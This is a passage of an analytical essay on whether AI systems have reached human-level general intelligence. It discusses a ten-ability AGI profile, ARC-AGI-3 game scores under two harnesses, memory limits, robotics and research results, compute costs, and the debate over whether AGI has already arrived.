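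The number of factors an analysis finds depends on which tests it includes. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 analyses, in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and Ilić found one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that omit relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble adequate test sets for people.

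The correlations can also arise without any general ability. Suppose five teams at a company each improve one skill, and every new model gains ten points on all five. The five skills then correlate perfectly across the company's models, even though work on one skill never helped another. A test on which every model scores zero has no effect on the correlations, so finding a weakness that all the models share requires comparing them with people.

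### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses tests adapted from human psychology to measure ten broad abilities. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system with all 100 would count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
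|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on the tests of memory storage, which include retelling a story after a delay and continuing to follow a user's corrections without a reminder. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on the tests of retrieval, which cover fluency and whether a model invents facts.

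In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website, so the profile is more than a year behind the leading systems. Some of the gaps have probably narrowed since, but models still invent facts. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model had the best score on a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers, with 54 on a scale from −100 to 100.

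The total also depends on the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however high its other scores are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average for a related reason. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero would reduce GPT-5's total to zero.

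Most of the profile measures how wide a range of things a model can do. A model can earn full marks for knowledge or mathematics with what it learned in training. Only memory storage and parts of on-the-spot reasoning test what it can learn afterwards.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning directly. In Chollet's earlier ARC puzzles, the solver saw a few worked examples, whereas ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. According to *Schema* (2026), each game is a grid of 64 × 64 cells, and the player has to act to find out how the game works and what counts as winning. Later levels recombine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for official evaluations and 55 private ones for a competition.

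*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures learning by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. To set the standard, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is $h$ actions and a system needs a larger number, $a$, its credit for the level is

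$$\Big(\frac{h}{a}\Big)^2.$$

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many keeps 1%. Later levels count for more. A system can therefore score very low either by failing to finish or by taking far more actions than the baseline.

People can solve every game, but a typical person wouldn't score 100%, because some players never complete a given level and half of those who do take at least the median number of actions. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

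When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by any leading model was 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's figures as revised in April. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded attempts by two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model understood an action's immediate effect but misunderstood the game as a whole.

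OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed this in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private games for two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game's screens to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to summarise the conversation when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

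| Reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, Standard harness | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Score, Provider Adapter harness | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Cost, Standard harness | $49,791 | $38,166 | $48,090 | $40,705 | $37,317 | $26,098 |
| Cost, Provider Adapter harness | $23,457 | $21,298 | $19,285 | $18,817 | $18,147 | $17,332 |

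With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

Astra's notes also give evidence on whether capable agents plan with a world model, a question that the theorems about such agents leave open. Astra recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact notation it made up as it went along, followed by sequences of moves. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote programs that modelled moving guards in a maze and checked its predictions against what happened. This is fairly direct evidence that Astra builds explicit models, at least when the rules are simple enough to write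 down.

Newer models had appeared by the end of November, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but a score of 99.9% leaves them almost no room to do better on this test.

### What the two harnesses show

In the headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW attributes Astra's best score to the software around it. TNW notes that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. It adds that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness.

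The harness can't be the whole explanation, because Sol scored far below Astra even with much the same help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game afresh at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Astra's scores with similar help were for a different set of games, but Astra also did far better than Sol in the Standard harness, where neither had the extra memory.

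The adapter supplies memory through features that also run in ChatGPT, and nothing in it is specific to these games. Similarly, the small networks could learn to reverse or copy strings only once they had a stack or a tape. So the learner that reached 99.9% is the network together with its memory, and neither would have reached that score alone.

With reasoning switched off, the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve in that setting, so most of the gain presumably came from keeping a fuller record of the game and of what the model had written about it.

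ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which supplies all the information needed and treats every company's model alike. But people who play the games remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter is arguably closer to human conditions. The Standard harness also requires the player to decide what will matter later and write it down. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness at maximum effort, which suggests that it often left out something it later needed.

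### Learning that lasts

Both harnesses keep what Astra learns only until the game ends. Astra's weights don't change while it plays, so anything it learns after training has to stay in its input or in searchable files, which Reynolds describes as a way to "fake persistence".

Several leading models accept a million tokens of input, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is roughly what a new employee would take in from speech alone by listening to a colleague for ten eight-hour days. At 150 words a minute, the colleague would say 72,000 words a day, or about 96,000 tokens. A working year of this speech would fill the models' input limit about 24 times.

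Summaries and searchable files help today's AI systems retain many facts, such as a customer's preferences. They seem less suited to skills that people acquire through long practice and can't easily put into words, such as an ear for a foreign language. A developer can store such skills in a model's weights by training it further, but that can make the model worse at other tasks, and today's systems don't routinely update their weights as they work. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in May 2026 Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini program, named learning from experience as something still missing.

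### Robots and research

Human-level ability, as defined here, doesn't include strength or dexterity, but controlling a robot also tests whether a system understands space and objects. Until recently, general models did this badly. On RoboDojo, a set of tasks for a simulated robot with two arms, Astra scored 29.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2, the next version, scored 64.9% in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. That was better than most of the systems built specifically for robots, and the model also improved on tasks that Anthropic says it never explicitly trained it on. The figures appear to be Anthropic's own, and they come from a simulation, which leaves out problems such as arms slipping or wearing out.

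The robot systems used in factories are still specialised. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate. Sorting parts is a much narrower task than making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Leading AI systems also have a mixed record in research. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points and lines. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and wrote a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. Both tasks have a definite test of success, namely whether the proof is valid and whether the operating system starts.

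Much research has no such test, and the researcher must also judge which question to pursue and whether the evidence answers it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The experiment covered only two papers, and stronger models have come out since. Most educated adults couldn't have produced an acceptable paper either, so the experiment is better evidence of how far the agents are from a trained researcher than of how far they are from human-level learning.

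### What the systems cost

Developers seldom disclose how much computation went into training their models. Meta was an exception in 2024, when it reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations. That is about 4% of the feasible budget and about 40 times the central estimate of the computation a human brain performs in thirty years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released comparable figures for the models discussed here.

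Running Astra on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817 in its best run, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or around $12.78 per game. By these figures, Astra cost 27 times as much as a person but needed about half as many actions. ARC Prize adds that most of the fee pays for people's time, and that at electricity prices, the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

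The prices also give a rough idea of how much computation Astra used. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, gives them as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, $342 buys between 7 million tokens, if all are output, and 34 million, if all are input. If each token takes $10^{12}$ operations, which is a guess because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, a game takes between $7\times10^{18}$ and $3.4\times10^{19}$ operations. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would need $6\times10^{17}$ for a ten-minute game, so Astra may have used 10 to 60 times as many.

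Matching people's experience therefore still takes far more computation than the brain seems to need, but the total is tiny compared with the computation used in training. Even the higher figure is less than a ten-millionth of $10^{27}$ operations. Users who can accept weaker performance can choose cheaper systems. Tom's Hardware reports that Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 13 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model that anyone can download. Gemini scores 59 on an index that combines several tests, and DeepSeek scores 32.

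### The claim that human-level AI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. They think general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, cover every possible task or work as a human mind does. No person is good at everything, and we judge that other people are intelligent from what they say and do. They argue that, by the same standard, systems that converse fluently, solve difficult mathematics problems and help with work in many fields are intelligent. Part of their evidence is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and GPT-4.5 at the same time. When the model had instructions to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time.

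Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues disagree, and blame the claim partly on the many definitions of AGI. Some definitions require a system to do a range of tasks already, and others require it to be able to learn them. The range may be all tasks, all tasks people can do, or only the important ones. They also argue, against Chen and colleagues, that language alone isn't enough, and cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. By the definition used here, a machine could still count as human-level if it spilled the coffee, but not if it couldn't work out where the cups were kept.

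LeCun argued in May that intelligence shows in how someone solves a new problem without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or learned skills, and he concluded that current language models aren't intelligent. Astra's results in September are hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because it worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games with less trial and error than most people need. LeCun could answer that Astra may have trained on similar games, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

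Others take positions between these two. Vinyals said that if someone had shown him today's models seven years earlier, he would probably have called them AGI. Demis Hassabis said in the same month that AGI was possible within five years, which implies that it hadn't arrived. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

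*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) holds the systems tested in 2025 to the standard of a well-educated adult and concludes that they don't meet it, because it requires matching that adult in every ability. I think that verdict is still right for the definition used here, mainly because of the systems' limited lasting memory. An adult who starts a new job is much better at it after a year, whereas today's systems improve mostly when their developers release a new version. Chen and colleagues have a stronger case if the question is what a system can do within a single conversation, where the leading models match or exceed an educated adult on most written tasks.

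### Broad learners and broadly trained ones

A system can score well on many benchmarks because it learns new tasks well or because it was trained on similar tasks. Suppose one company builds a system that can learn any card game from its rules, and another trains a system on 10,000 card games. On a test of 100 games, both might win equally often. Their results would differ only on a game unlike any of the 10,000, and a tester who hasn't seen the training data doesn't know which game that would be.

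Epoch AI describes the same problem as a choice between two worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The amount that companies spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though they might spend it even if training on one task helped with many others.

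Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, propose comparing AI systems with people on ten cognitive faculties, using tasks that developers haven't seen. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to create such tasks. Keeping tasks secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer who knows the format can still produce thousands of similar tasks for training. For example, anyone can imitate the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3.

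A result would still have some value after this sort of training, since the experiments with scrambled digits showed that broad training can produce a broader learner. But the test scores don't measure how far that learning extends, for instance whether a system that quickly masters grid games would be as quick to learn bookkeeping at an unfamiliar firm.

A developer could test how much a model's learning depends on familiar material by training two copies, one without any material that resembles the test, and comparing how much experience each needs to learn the task. At the scale of the leading systems, this would double an already enormous training cost. Two smaller models, trained with $10^{24}$ operations each, would together use 0.2% of the feasible budget, although a small model may depend more on familiar material than a large one does. Alternatively, the developer could give a system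 a real job for several months, with the same instruction a new employee gets, and record how its mistakes decline. The system would have to learn about particular customers, colleagues and exceptions that its earlier training could not have covered.
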